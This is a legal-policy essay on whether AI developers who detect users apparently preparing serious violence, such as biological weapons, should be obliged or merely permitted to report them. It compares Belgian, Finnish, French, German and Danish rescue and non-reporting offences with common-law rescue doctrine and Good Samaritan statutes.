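# Duty to rescue or permission to intervene: what the law should ask of AI developers who detect serious misuse

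## What is the difference between a duty to rescue and a permission to intervene?

A duty to rescue is a legal obligation to help a person in danger, and anyone who fails to help can face a penalty or have to pay damages. A permission to intervene is the legal freedom to choose whether to help, usually with some protection for those who do. Lawyers developed both ideas for people who come across a drowning stranger or a road accident. Courts, legislators and prosecutors are now asking how far they fit AI developers, the companies that train AI models and run them as services, because a developer can sometimes see from a user's conversations that the user may be preparing to kill. The question became urgent in February 2026, when a person whose ChatGPT account OpenAI had suspended, reportedly without telling the police, killed eight people at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The legal scholar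 Anat Lior starts from this event in *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?*

### The worked case

Suppose a paying subscriber to an AI model asks a series of questions over three weeks that together suggest work towards a biological weapon, though none is damning alone. The developer's detection system automatically flags the conversations as looking dangerous and sends them to a human reviewer. The reviewer reads them all and is worried, but cannot decide what to do.

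The doubt is reasonable, because the reviewer does not know where the user works or whether anything has happened outside the chat. In Grenada Chronicle's *The chatbot murder guide* (2026), the Oxford researcher Fazl Barez gives the example of a graduate student who studies dangerous pathogens to understand and reduce the risk from them, and whose questions could look alarming without context. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that a company may see its model give help with a weapon but never see the harm that follows, because the harm happens outside its systems. It is also uncertain how often such flags concern harmless users.

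Developers have already faced versions of this case. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked attempts to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026). The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* relays a Wall Street Journal finding that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT about biological weapons and poisons since the summer of 2025. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not report any of them to the authorities, and no law required it to report them. The number needs some care because OpenAI told the Journal that most of the queries concerned poisons (Pearl, 2026, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*).

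### What the reviewer could do

The possible responses run from the least intrusive to the most:

1. Refuse. The model declines the dangerous requests and goes on answering the rest. Nobody outside the conversation learns anything. In OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company says it trains its models to refuse instructions that could meaningfully enable violence while still answering neutral questions asked for factual or educational reasons.
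2. Limit or close the account. The developer can restrict some subjects, suspend access while a human looks, or ban the user altogether. When OpenAI bans someone, it says, it may also ban that person's other accounts and try to stop new ones, and the user can appeal. A harmless customer loses a service they paid for. With a dangerous one, the developer loses its view of what the person does next.
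3. Preserve records. The developer keeps the conversations and account details beyond the date on which it would normally delete them, in case investigators need them. Nothing leaves the company, but private writing that the user expected to disappear stays on file.
4. Contact the user. The reviewer asks what the questions are for. A student with a supervisor and a laboratory could clear the matter up in a day, whereas an attacker would learn that someone is watching.
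5. Refer the user to an authority. A referral is a developer's report of a user to the police or another public body. The user's name and words leave the company, officers may turn up at the door, and the developer cannot take any of it back.
6. Warn possible victims. This makes sense when the user has named a target. In the worked case there is nobody in particular to warn, and a warning to the public at large, on evidence this thin, would frighten many people to little purpose.

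A developer can combine these, and usually would. The important dividing line is between contacting the user and making a referral. Before a referral, the developer is managing its own service and files, and its terms of use will normally cover what it does. A referral discloses a customer's private words to someone else, which raises issues of privacy law, police powers and possible lawsuits.

OpenAI's published thresholds for notifying the police differ slightly. Its general statement on violence commits it to notify them when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* says only that the company may notify law enforcement in "egregious cases". Imminence is a better test for a shooting planned for Friday than for the worked case, a project that could take months, where a reviewer who waits until harm is imminent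 may wait too long. OpenAI does say its criteria are flexible, because a user planning violence may never mention the target, means or timing.

### Acts and omissions

In most English-speaking countries, someone who walks past a stranger already drowning in a pond has usually committed no legal wrong. Pushing the stranger in would be an act, but walking past is an omission, which leads to liability only where a duty to act already exists. The common justification is that a duty to rescue restricts liberty more than a prohibition does. Anyone can obey a rule against pushing people into ponds while doing almost anything else, whereas a rule that requires rescue dictates what a person must do at that moment.

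It can be hard to tell an act from an omission. In *Airedale NHS Trust v Bland* (1993) the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, allowed doctors to withdraw treatment from a patient in a persistent vegetative state. Lord Goff classed the withdrawal as an omission and held that a lethal injection would have been an act, though in both cases a doctor does something and the patient dies.

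The worked case can involve both an omission and acts by the developer. If the reviewer closes the file and tells nobody, the developer has omitted to report. If the model meanwhile keeps answering the user's questions, each answer is an act. The developer therefore resembles a bystander in failing to report, but a supplier in providing the service. An argument that bystanders owe nothing covers, at most, the failure to report. The claims against OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge divide the same way, as Jung (2026) explains in the Korean column *AI & LAW*. The plaintiffs complain that the company did not tell the police, and separately that it designed a product that went along with a user's violent thoughts.

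### Civil law, common law and two kinds of liability

Most of the world's legal systems are based on either civil law or common law, and the two traditions differ in how they treat a failure to act. In civil-law countries, which include most of continental Europe, Latin America and much of Africa, the law is based mainly on a written code enacted by the legislature. Many of these codes punish a person who could safely have helped someone in peril and did not. In common-law countries, chiefly England and the places that took their law from it, such as the United States and most of Canada, much of the law comes from judges' decisions, which later courts follow, alongside statutes. Common-law judges never developed a general duty to help someone in peril. Some places mix the two traditions. Quebec, for example, uses civil law for private disputes but shares a federal criminal code with the rest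 of Canada.

"Civil" also has a second, unrelated meaning. In both families, a civil claim is a private lawsuit for compensation. In a criminal prosecution, the state brings the case, must meet a high standard of proof, and seeks a fine or a prison sentence. In a civil claim, the injured person or their family brings the case, usually on a lower standard of proof in common-law countries, and must show that the defendant's failure contributed to the harm. France allows both a prosecution and a civil claim for the same failure to assist a person in danger.

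Whether the law enforces a duty to report through damages or prosecution matters a good deal to the reviewer. Suppose the reviewer closes the file and the user later loses interest and hurts nobody. Nobody can claim damages, because nobody was harmed. A prosecutor might still have a case, since a legislature can make it an offence for a developer to know enough and stay silent, even if no attack follows. If an attack does follow, the families who sue have to persuade a court that a referral would have led the police to prevent it, and that may be the hardest part of their case.

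### Four legal positions

The distinction between permission and duty is too coarse to describe a reviewer's position when deciding whether to refer a case. There are at least four possible positions, and they differ in what happens if the developer turns out to be wrong.

| Legal position | The developer refers a user who proves harmless | The developer stays silent about a user who proves dangerous |
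|---|---|---|
| Forbidden to disclose | Liability for the disclosure | No liability for the silence |
| Free to disclose | The user may still sue, for example over privacy | No liability for the silence |
| Free and protected from suit | No liability if the developer acted in good faith | No liability for the silence |
| Obliged to disclose | No liability, if the statute adds protection to the duty | A penalty, damages or both |

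A reviewer who is forbidden to disclose can refuse requests, close the account and keep the file where the law allows it, but cannot report the user unless an exception applies. Therapists start from roughly this position because they owe their patients strict confidentiality. Lior points out that AI companies in the United States work under much weaker rules, with no comprehensive federal privacy law, and concludes that a duty to warn would be easier to justify for them than it was for therapists. Prohibitions usually have exceptions for emergencies, but someone must then decide whether a case qualifies. Under Korean law, according to Jung, a company that volunteers a user's conversations to investigators can expect a dispute over whether an urgent interest in someone's life or body justified the disclosure. The reviewer in the worked case would have to defend a judgment of urgency that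 they do not feel able to make.

A permission to intervene leaves the decision to the reviewer and the employer. This is broadly the American position on planned violence. Federal law requires platforms to report child sexual abuse material, as The New Republic's *AI Chatbots Are Unleashing Violence Among Kids* notes, but no equivalent rule covers signs of violence that a chatbot company's systems flag. The reviewer may call the police, or may decide that the user is probably a student and do nothing. If the reviewer calls and the police search the flat of someone who is in fact a student, the developer could face a lawsuit. This risk encourages developers to stay silent, because they face no legal liability for doing so under this approach.

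Good Samaritan protection shields a person who helps in good faith from liability for harm done in helping, which removes the pressure created by the threat of a lawsuit. The reviewer is as free to decide as before, but an honest mistake no longer exposes the developer to damages. The mistaken referral still harms the student just as much, and the student now has nobody to claim damages from.

Under an obligation, the reviewer has to decide whether the file meets the statutory threshold rather than whether to tell someone, and being unsure is no longer a comfortable reason to do nothing. A duty to report is a legal obligation to tell an authority about a danger or a crime, and it is narrower than a duty to rescue. Diab's *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* lists three Canadian examples: doctors who suspect child abuse, banks that detect suspicious transactions, and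 internet providers that find child pornography on their systems. Diab thinks AI companies are in a different situation because they have to predict what a person will do from fragments of language. Lawmakers also have to decide whom the obligation binds. A criminal rule that applies to everyone could bind the reviewer personally, while a rule for companies would apply to the employer.

These categories are distinct in theory, but a developer may not know which one applies to it. Jung describes a company that risks a negligence claim if it does not report and a privacy claim if it does. A developer this unsure of the law bears the burdens of both a prohibition and an obligation, without the clear instruction that either would give.

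### Looking, stopping and reporting

Public debate tends to group a developer's possible duties into a single responsibility. ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) covers letters that 21 American prosecutors sent to AI companies on 3 December 2026. In one sentence, the prosecutors accuse many platforms of failing to "flag or terminate" dangerous conversations "or alert law enforcement". Flagging, terminating and alerting are separate duties, and a legislature could impose any one of them without the others.

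A duty to look for serious misuse, meaning use of a model to prepare death or grave injury to others, applies before the reviewer has any file to read. Some developers already look. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists automated detection and user reports among the company's methods. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) makes a case for requiring detection. It argues that a developer able to detect an accumulating pattern of harm breaches its duty of care if it does not, and may not design its system so that detection is impossible and then cite privacy as the reason. The paper concerns harms to users themselves, such as emotional dependency on a chatbot, so a further argument is needed to cover strangers whom a user might attack. The civil liberties lawyer Jenin Younes told Al Jazeera, in an article republished by Grenada Chronicle, that forcing companies to build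 a surveillance system was "probably a bridge too far".

A duty to stop serving the user is much less intrusive, because the developer can meet it without telling anyone. A California Assembly analysis describes such a bill for companion chatbots. If a user credibly states an intent to harm themselves or others, the operator must show a warning with crisis line details. If the user does so again within 72 hours, the operator must pause the conversation until a human moderator has reviewed it, and the operator's own policy governs what the moderator does next. In the worked case, a similar rule would stop the answers while the reviewer decided what to do. This is also the duty a developer can least easily resist by calling itself a bystander, because continuing to answer is an act.

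A duty to report applies once the developer knows something. Lior favours a narrow version that would arise only after a system had flagged a user and humans had reviewed the flag. That comes close to requiring actual knowledge, meaning awareness of specific facts, not just the ability to discover them. Lior acknowledges the risk that a company could escape the duty by looking less. In The New York Times' *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026), Marple, who runs the nonprofit Maiden Labs, goes further and proposes that chatbot companies file suspicious-activity reports, as banks do. Zadig, Yahoo's security chief, objects that compulsion might make companies agents of the government and turn their investigations into unconstitutional searches. That objection seems stronger against a duty to look than against a duty to pass on what a company has already found for its own reasons.

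Separating the duties also resolves an apparent contradiction. ABC News reports that OpenAI has no mandatory policy of alerting police about users who indicate a plan to harm others, yet OpenAI had said in April that it notifies police of imminent and credible risks. Both can be true if "mandatory" means enforceable by someone outside the company. OpenAI looks for misuse, stops it and sometimes reports it under its own rules, which it can change.

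The Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911*, a summary of a report from New York University's Center on Tech Policy, shows one way to treat the duties differently. The proposal provides for human-reviewed referrals when a threat of serious violence is credible, specific and imminent, but it includes no general duty to monitor. It leaves the provider discretion over material that is concerning but not clearly illegal. The provider would probably have that discretion in the worked case, because the reviewer hasn't identified a target or a date.

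## What do Belgium, Finland and other civil-law countries require of a bystander?

Civil-law countries usually treat failure to rescue and failure to report a planned crime as separate offences. Finland, France, Germany and Denmark have both, while Belgium has a general offence only for failure to rescue. Non-reporting offences fit the worked case better, because a user who asks alarming questions about pathogens may be planning a crime but has not yet put anyone in immediate danger.

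### Belgium's offence of failing to help

In 1961, Belgium's parliament added article 422bis to the Criminal Code, making it a crime to leave someone in grave danger. Some members had wanted a broader law. *Projet de loi érigeant en délit certaines abstentions coupables* (1960), Pierson's report for the justice committee, describes a bill from the mid-1950s that would also have punished anyone who could prevent a crime against another person's bodily integrity and deliberately did not. Article 422bis contains only the duty to help a person in danger. The broader bill would have applied much more directly to the reviewer, since the purpose of a referral is to prevent a crime. Under Belgian criminal procedure, people who witness an attack on someone's life must inform the public prosecutor, but there is no penalty for failing to do so.

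Article 422bis makes it an offence to fail to give or get help for someone in grave danger, after seeing that person's condition or hearing about it from those who ask for help. Opgenhaffen goes through the elements of the offence in *Schuldig verzuim*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Leuven.

The danger must be serious, real and present. A merely potential or apparent danger does not count, nor does danger to property or animals, or danger that has passed by the time the bystander refuses to help. The cause is irrelevant, so the victim of an attack has the same claim to help as the victim of a heart attack. Courts judge the danger as it stood when the bystander faced it, which should protect someone whose sensible decision later turned out to be wrong.

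To be guilty, the bystander must also be aware of the danger and choose not to act. A well-meant motive is no defence, but carelessness or lack of insight is not enough. Colette-Basecq's *L'erreur fautive de diagnostic n'est pas assimilable à l'abstention coupable* takes the same view of a medical case, concluding that a negligent misdiagnosis is not a culpable failure to help. According to Opgenhaffen, the offence is aimed at selfishness and indifference, not incompetence.

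Nobody has to take a serious risk, or expose others to one, to help. A bystander can help personally or get someone else to do it. The help need not succeed, but it has to be a real attempt to remove the danger as far as possible, and Opgenhaffen notes that diagnosing the problem and prescribing a remedy is not enough. For the reviewer, calling the police would probably count as getting help, but writing a worried note in the company's internal files probably would not.

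The penalty under the old Code was eight days to one year in prison, a fine of €50 to €500, or both. Statutory surcharges multiplied the fine. Towards the end of the old Code's time in force the multiplier was ten, so the real maximum was about €5,000.

### The new Belgian Code

Belgium has since replaced its 1867 Criminal Code with a new one, which took effect on 1 September 2026. The Chamber of Representatives' *Projet de loi relatif à la mise en concordance des dispositions légales* (2025) gives 8 April 2026 because Parliament published the Code on 8 April 2024 and originally provided for it to take effect two years later. An amendment in the Chamber then moved the date to 1 September to give courts and others more time to prepare. The government's notice, news.belgium.be's *Justice : harmonisation du nouveau Code pénal* (2026), confirms the later date, and codedelaroute.be's *Nouveau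 code pénal et adaptations de la loi relative à la police* (2026) still gave it five days beforehand.

Failures to help before 1 September 2026 remain subject to the old penalty. LexGO's *New Belgian Criminal Code enters into force* explains that an accused person is entitled to the more favourable of the two laws, which here is the old one.

Culpable failure to help is article 299 in the committee text that the Belgian Chamber of Representatives printed in 2024. The final Code probably keeps that number, because the trafficking articles in the committee text have the same numbers as in the final Code, as listed in EMN Belgium's *New Criminal Code enters into force in Belgium*. The wording is close to that of 1961 and keeps the same two ways of learning about the danger, but it now states that the failure must be deliberate. Article 302 removes the offence where helping would have seriously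 endangered the bystander or anyone else. Article 303 spares a person who did not see the danger personally and who could believe, from the way the request for help came, that it was not serious or that answering it was risky.

The penalty has gone up considerably. The new Code sorts sentences into eight levels and puts failing to help at level 2, which allows up to three years in prison. If the person in danger dies, article 301 raises the offence to level 3, which means more than three and up to five years. Judges can go lower for mitigating circumstances, and they must consider whether the person in danger was a child or otherwise vulnerable. Article 300 sets the same level 2 penalty for refusing a lawful order to help, for example in a fire or when the police catch someone in the act. Article 300 would matter to a developer only once an authority had made such an order.

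### Finland's two offences

Chapter 21, section 15 of Finland's Criminal Code makes neglect of rescue an offence. It applies to a person who knows that someone else is in mortal danger, or in serious danger to their health, and does not give or obtain the help that could reasonably be expected given the bystander's means and the situation. The penalty is a fine or up to six months in prison. Much like the Belgian offence, it applies when someone is already in danger and a bystander knows it. It has no separate exception for risky rescues because the reasonableness test covers them.

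Chapter 15, section 10 creates a separate offence of failing to report a serious offence. The 2021 version, translated in the University of Nottingham's *Offences against administration of justice*, lists about forty crimes, from genocide and treason to murder, robbery and aggravated drug offences. The list explicitly includes violation of the prohibition of biological weapons. It also includes terrorist offences and aggravated endangerment of health, either of which a biological attack might also involve.

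A person is guilty under section 10 only if all of the following are true:

- They know that one of the listed crimes is imminent.
- They tell neither the authorities nor the person in danger "when there is still time to prevent the offence".
- Somebody then commits the crime, or makes an attempt that is itself punishable.

The penalty is again a fine or up to six months in prison. Section 10 exempts people who could have prevented the crime only by reporting a current or former spouse, a cohabiting partner, a sibling, a parent, a child or someone similarly close. It has no exemption for customer relationships or commercial confidentiality, so a developer would not be exempt because the person it failed to report was a subscriber.

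The last condition narrows the offence. If the reviewer knows of an imminent attack and says nothing, but the user gives up before reaching a punishable attempt, the reviewer has committed no offence under section 10. This prevents prosecutions when nothing happened, but it makes guilt depend partly on luck. Two reviewers could make the same decision on the same evidence, and only the one whose user went ahead could face a trial.

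### France, Germany and Denmark

The rescue offences in these countries resemble the Belgian one but differ somewhat in reach. Article 223-6 of the French Penal Code has two parts, each with a maximum of five years in prison and a fine of €75,000 in ordinary cases. One punishes a person who voluntarily fails to help someone in peril, either personally or by calling for help, when this was possible without risk. The other punishes a person who could have prevented a serious crime, or a lesser offence against someone's bodily integrity, by immediate action and without risk. The second part closely resembles the provision that Belgium considered and left out. It is still hard to apply to three weeks of ambiguous questions, because "immediate action" suggests a crime that is about to happen in front of the bystander.

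Germany's section 323c covers accidents, common danger and emergencies. It requires help that is necessary and can reasonably be expected of the person, and it carries up to one year in prison. Denmark's section 253 covers people in evident danger of losing their lives. Denmark's section 185 requires people to do what they can, by timely warning or otherwise, to avert a fire, explosion, shipwreck or similar disaster that endangers life. The release of a pathogen could count as such a disaster, although the examples in section 185 are mostly events already under way.

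The Netherlands has a much milder rule. In an answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the Dutch government explained that failing to help is only a minor offence under article 450 of the Dutch code. It said the penalty is fairly light because prosecutors need not prove that the failure was intentional. Belgium instead requires a deliberate failure and punishes it more heavily.

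Non-reporting offences vary a good deal more, especially in how early the duty begins.

| Country | What the person must know | Must the crime go ahead? | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland (chapter 15, section 10) | A listed crime is imminent | Yes, or at least a punishable attempt | Six months |
| France (article 434-1) | A serious crime whose effects it is still possible to prevent or limit, or whose perpetrators may commit others | The wording presupposes a crime, so its application to a mere plan is doubtful | Three years |
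| Germany (section 138) | Credible information that someone is planning or carrying out a listed crime | No, but a court may waive punishment if nobody attempts it | Five years |
| Denmark (section 141) | Someone intends a crime that endangers life, among others | Yes, or at least an attempt | Three years |

The German duty starts earliest, because Section 138 applies as soon as a person credibly learns of a plan, provided the crime or its result can still be averted. Unlike the Finnish provision, the section does not name biological weapons, but it covers murder and some forms of poisoning that endanger the public. A German reviewer with credible information about a planned attack therefore could not wait for it to become imminent before reporting it. German law also punishes, by up to one year in prison, someone who has credible information and recklessly fails to report it. The recklessness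 concerns only the failure to report, so a vague suspicion is still not enough to create the duty.

Denmark's section 141 requires more than a report. A person who knows of the intended crime must do what is in their power to prevent it, if necessary by telling the authorities. A developer could comply without a referral if it had another way to stop the user, but it would struggle to find one, because closing an account does not stop someone who already has what they wanted or can open an account elsewhere.

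These laws also contain exemptions. France generally exempts close relatives of the offender and people legally bound to professional secrecy. Germany has special rules for clergy and more limited ones for relatives, lawyers and doctors. An ordinary promise of privacy in a developer's terms of service would not put its staff in any of these groups.

### How prosecutors use these offences

The best-known recent rescue prosecution arose from an incident in a bank lobby in Essen, Germany. In October 2016 a man in his eighties collapsed there on a public holiday. Security cameras recorded four customers, one after another, walking around or stepping over him to use the cash machines. A fifth called for help. The man died in hospital some days later. In September 2017 a local court fined three of the four between €2,400 and €3,600 each under section 323c. Medical evidence indicated that earlier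 help would not have saved him, but this was no defence, because the German offence is failing to help, and the prosecution does not have to prove that help would have worked.

The defendants said they had taken the man for a sleeping homeless person, but the court did not accept this. The recordings mattered because they showed what each customer could see and what each did next. A developer's systems would give a prosecutor a similar record of which conversations a reviewer opened, when, and for how long. That record would show what the reviewer read but not what they concluded from it, and a series of questions about microbiology is much harder to interpret than a man lying motionless on a floor.

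Prosecutors appear to bring such cases rarely, but reliable figures for comparing countries are scarce. National totals would also be hard to interpret. Some bystanders leave no trace, and when a driver flees an accident, the failure to help tends to get less attention than the more serious charges. A low number of prosecutions could mean that most people help, that prosecutors cannot prove knowledge, or that they think a fine for a frightened passer-by is not worth a trial. None of these explanations would apply easily to a company that reviews dangerous conversations every day and records its decisions.

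### The reviewer under Belgian and Finnish law

Neither country's rescue offence requires the bystander to know who the victim is. Someone who hears screams from a burning house has to call the fire brigade even without knowing who lives there. But a person must already be in danger, and in the worked case it is difficult to say that anyone is. The potential victims are whoever would be nearby if the user succeeded in making a weapon and released it. Finland's non-reporting offence depends instead on knowledge of a crime, so the reviewer does not need to identify anyone at risk and could comply by telling the police.

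Timing is the next obstacle in Belgium, because a project that might produce a weapon in several months is a potential danger, which Opgenhaffen excludes. The answer could change if the user had already grown a dangerous pathogen in a flat, since the neighbours might then be in present danger whatever the user intended. But the reviewer would have to know about the pathogen, and nothing in the worked case shows that it exists.

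Finnish law also has an imminence requirement, which applies to the listed crime. The crime of violating the prohibition of biological weapons covers making or possessing one as well as using one, so a user who is about to start production could be close to committing it long before any attack. The duty would therefore arise earlier than under OpenAI's general threshold for notifying the police, which refers to an imminent risk of harm to others. It still requires some sign that the user is moving from questions to production, and the reviewer has not found one.

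The strongest defence for the reviewer in both countries is lack of knowledge. The Belgian offence covers a person who sees the danger or hears about it from someone asking for help, and a reviewer who receives only an automatic flag has done neither. Reading the conversations comes closer to seeing the danger, but the user's questions are ones a student might also ask. If the user's sister wrote to the developer that her brother was growing something lethal in the garage and begged it to intervene, the developer would have heard about the danger from someone asking for help. It could then rely on article 303 only if the circumstances allowed it to believe that she was not serious or that helping was risky.

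Finland's section 10 uses the word "knows", and a reviewer who thinks the user could equally be a student or an attacker does not know that a crime is imminent. On these facts, a reviewer who closes the file probably commits no offence in either country. But if the user writes on the twenty-second day that the weapon is ready and names a railway station, the same reviewer would have much more trouble arguing that they only suspected a crime. Courts would still have to decide how sure a person must be in the many cases between these two. None of these offences requires anyone to look for such information.

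Finland and Belgium also punish some false reports, which may worry a reviewer who fears making a mistake. Finland punishes false denunciation by up to three years in prison, six times the maximum for failing to report. Belgium treats failing to help as the more serious offence, at level 2. A malicious false accusation made in writing to an authority is a level 1 offence there, for which a judge cannot impose prison. Honest reporters have little to fear from either country's offence, because the Belgian one requires malice and the Finnish one requires false information, and an accurate copy of what the user wrote is not false information. These rules do not settle whether the disclosure breaches privacy law.

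### Companies, and companies abroad

The reviewer is an employee, and a prosecutor may prefer to charge the employer. Belgium has allowed the prosecution of companies since 1999. The offence must be closely connected with the company's purpose or interests, or someone must have committed it on the company's behalf. The new Code keeps this form of liability, and Franssen, a law professor at Liège, discusses its article on legal persons. In principle, a developer could therefore be guilty of failing to help. The prosecutor would have to show that the company itself knew of the danger and deliberately did nothing. This would be easier if the reviewer had sent the file to senior managers and they had decided not to refer it.

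Companies have their own scale of fines under the new Code. According to LexGO, a level 3 fine, which would apply if someone died, is more than €360,000 and up to €600,000. A surcharge adds a quarter, bringing the maximum to €750,000. That is a serious sum for a small firm, but it would have little effect on a large developer, which would probably worry more about the publicity.

Another part of the new Code could matter more to a developer that keeps serving a user whose plans it knows. According to LexGO, a person or company can be guilty of participating in someone else's crime by failing to act, if the failure directly helps the crime. The contribution must be significant, and the participant must make it knowingly and intentionally. A developer that was merely slow or unsure would not meet that standard, but one that understood the plan and kept answering the user would be at greater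 risk of liability.

In Finland, by contrast, a court can fine a company only for offences for which the Criminal Code specifically provides corporate liability, and chapter 15 contains no such provision for failing to report a serious offence. The duty falls on individuals, who in the worked case are the reviewer and any manager who has read the file. The least senior person involved might therefore face the clearest legal risk while the employer that wrote the referral policy faced none. German criminal law does not apply to companies, though authorities can impose an administrative fine on a company when one of its leaders commits an offence that breaches the company's duties. France and Denmark can prosecute companies under their criminal codes.

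Most of the large AI developers are based outside these countries, and it is not obvious where an offence of omission takes place. Belgium's highest court faced a related problem in 2015, when it upheld the conviction of Yahoo, an American company with no office in Belgium, for refusing to give a Belgian prosecutor data that would identify certain users. The court located the offence in Belgium because Yahoo had to deliver the data there and took an active part in Belgian economic life. A prosecutor could argue by analogy that a developer with Belgian subscribers owes help in Belgium to a person in danger there. The analogy is imperfect because Yahoo had received a specific request from an authority, while the duty to help exists without one.

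Under chapter 1 of the *Criminal Code* published by Finland's Ministry of Justice, an omission takes place both where the person should have acted and where the consequence specified in the definition of the offence occurred. Suppose that the reviewer works in California and the user attacks people in Helsinki. The reviewer could have contacted the Finnish police from California, so that is plausibly where the reviewer should have acted. A prosecutor would probably argue that the attack in Helsinki is the consequence. The defence could reply that under section 10 the attack is only a condition for punishing the silence, not a consequence of it.

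If the defence won that point, the prosecutor would have few alternatives. Finnish law covers offences that foreigners commit abroad against Finns only if the maximum sentence is more than six months in prison, and the maximum for both of Finland's offences is exactly six months. Finnish law can also apply to Finnish citizens abroad, such as a reviewer working in California. For an offence like this one, though, the conduct must also be punishable where it took place, and most American states do not punish a bystander's silence. Prosecuting an offence committed abroad also usually requires an order from the Prosecutor General. A reviewer working in Helsinki has none of these defences, even if the employer, the servers and the user are all somewhere else.

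## Where does the common law leave rescue to choice, and where does it not?

In most common-law jurisdictions, a reviewer who closes the file commits no crime, and the families of later victims cannot win damages just by showing that the reviewer could have called the police. The general rule is that nobody has to rescue a person whose danger they did not cause. Courts make exceptions for someone who created the danger, has begun a rescue, or has a special relationship with one of the people involved, meaning one that creates a legal duty to protect someone. Legislatures have added other duties by statute. Judges developed the exceptions for people such as boat captains and psychologists, and plaintiffs are now trying to apply them to AI developers.

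### Two drownings

In *Yania v. Bigan* (1959), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that John Bigan, a strip-mine operator, had a moral duty but no legal one to rescue a drowning visitor. Joseph Yania, who ran another strip mine, had come to discuss business in 1957, and Bigan asked him for help starting a pump in a trench that held eight to ten feet of water. Yania jumped in from a wall at least 16 feet high and drowned. His widow sued, alleging that Bigan had taunted him into jumping, had not warned him about the water and had made no attempt to save him. Bigan asked for dismissal without a trial, so the judges had to assume that all this was true. They still dismissed the claim, because Bigan had a legal duty to rescue Yania only if he was legally responsible for putting him in peril. He was not, since Yania was an adult of sound mind who could see the danger and chose to jump.

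A developer could borrow part of this reasoning, since its users are mostly adults who make their own choices. But Yania's choice killed only him, whereas a user's choice to attack other people can harm those who had no say in it.

Canada's leading case concerns a boat trip on Lake Ontario in May 1966. Kenneth MacLaren was taking friends home in his cabin cruiser when one of them, Roland Matthews, fell overboard into very cold water. MacLaren reversed towards him and cut the engines, but the boat drifted away. After three or four minutes another guest, John Horsley, dived in to help and died, probably of shock from the cold. In the Ontario High Court of Justice's *Matthews et al. v. MacLaren et al* (1969), Justice Lacourcière accepted that a person on a dock can ignore a drowning stranger and even refuse to throw a life ring. But he held that the master of a pleasure boat owes more than that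 to an invited guest, and that MacLaren, who had drunk too much, was negligent in not turning the boat round and approaching bow first. Horsley's family won their claim, but Matthews's family lost theirs because Matthews might have died as soon as he hit the water.

They lost on appeal. Binchy's survey *Torts* (1974) reports that the Supreme Court of Canada agreed that MacLaren had a duty to rescue his guest but refused, by three votes to two, to hold him liable for the second rescuer's death. The majority reasoned that MacLaren's mistakes had not put Matthews in any new danger that could have induced Horsley to dive in. It also thought that the expert witnesses had set a standard of "textbook perfection" in hindsight. A developer that made a late or clumsy referral would hope for the same tolerance.

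### What Good Samaritan statutes protect

Since the common law leaves the decision to the bystander, legislatures have tried to make helping less risky. Every American state has some form of Good Samaritan protection, and Canada's provinces have similar laws. Ontario's Good Samaritan Act of 2001 covers people who act voluntarily and without a reasonable expectation of payment, whether they are health professionals giving emergency care outside a hospital or anyone else giving first aid at the scene. The Act protects them if they were merely careless but not if they were grossly negligent, meaning that they fell very far below the care the situation called for.

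Expecting payment can decide whether a rescuer is liable. A Texas doctor who stepped in to help deliver a baby escaped liability partly because he proved that he had not expected a fee. A helper can also lose protection by already owing the injured person a duty of care, as under Ireland's 2011 statute. That statute does not protect helpers who act in bad faith or with gross negligence either.

A rescuer's legal protection can also depend on the kind of help given. In 2008 California's highest court ruled on the case of a woman who had pulled a co-worker from a crashed car because she feared it would explode. The co-worker was paralysed and alleged that the rescue had damaged her spine. The court held that the state's statute protected only emergency medical care, and that pulling someone from a car was not medical. The legislature extended the protection to other kinds of emergency help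 the next year. England's Social Action, Responsibility and Heroism Act 2015 is weaker than any of these laws. It requires judges to consider whether a person was acting heroically or for the benefit of society, but it gives no immunity.

Most Good Samaritan statutes would probably do little to protect a developer that refers a user to the police. The reviewer who reads the conversations is paid and is not at the scene of an emergency. More importantly, these statutes mainly concern rescuers who injure the person they are trying to rescue. A mistaken referral injures the user, whom nobody was trying to rescue, and the user's complaint would be about privacy or reputation. A legislature that wanted to protect honest referrals would have to say so specifically.

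### Does supplying the model create the danger?

A person who creates a danger, even by accident, may have to deal with it. In *R v Miller* (1983), a squatter in an English house fell asleep holding a lit cigarette, woke to find the mattress smouldering, and went back to sleep in another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had realised what was happening and done nothing about it. The prosecution did not have to show that he meant to start the fire. American civil law has a similar principle. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary by the American Law Institute, someone whose conduct creates a continuing risk of physical harm of a kind characteristic of that conduct must take reasonable care to prevent or reduce the harm, even if the conduct was blameless.

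This exception could give a developer a duty it did not have at the start. Suppose the model answered a user's early questions because each looked like coursework, but a reviewer who reads three weeks of them together sees that the answers may have helped the user make progress toward a weapon. Closing the account would not undo that help, so if the developer has to reduce a risk it contributed to, a referral may be the only effective way. But if the model refused every dangerous request, the developer contributed little more than a library that lent the user a textbook, and the exception would be hard to apply.

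The nearest decision on supply that I would compare is about heroin.

In *R v Evans* (2009), a young woman supplied heroin to her 16-year-old half-sister, who injected herself and overdosed. The supplier saw the symptoms and did not call for help. Because the half-sister had chosen to inject, the supply alone did not make the supplier guilty of manslaughter. But the English Court of Appeal held that someone who has contributed to a situation must take reasonable steps to save the other person once they know, or ought to know, that it has become life-threatening. Supplying a model is lawful, unlike supplying heroin, and the reviewer is not watching anyone die, but a plaintiff would still rely on the same combination of supply and later knowledge.

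So access to a model probably does not count as creating the danger, while specific and useful help with a weapon might. Even then, a plaintiff would have to address the user's own criminal choice and the possibility that the user could have found the same information elsewhere. In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) found many obstacles to holding companies liable for what their models generate, and concluded that the outcome depends heavily on the technical design. They opposed both blanket immunity and broad liability. Their analysis concerns liability for the output itself. A duty based on a risk the developer created innocently would avoid some of those obstacles, because the wrong would be the developer's failure to act after it understood the risk.

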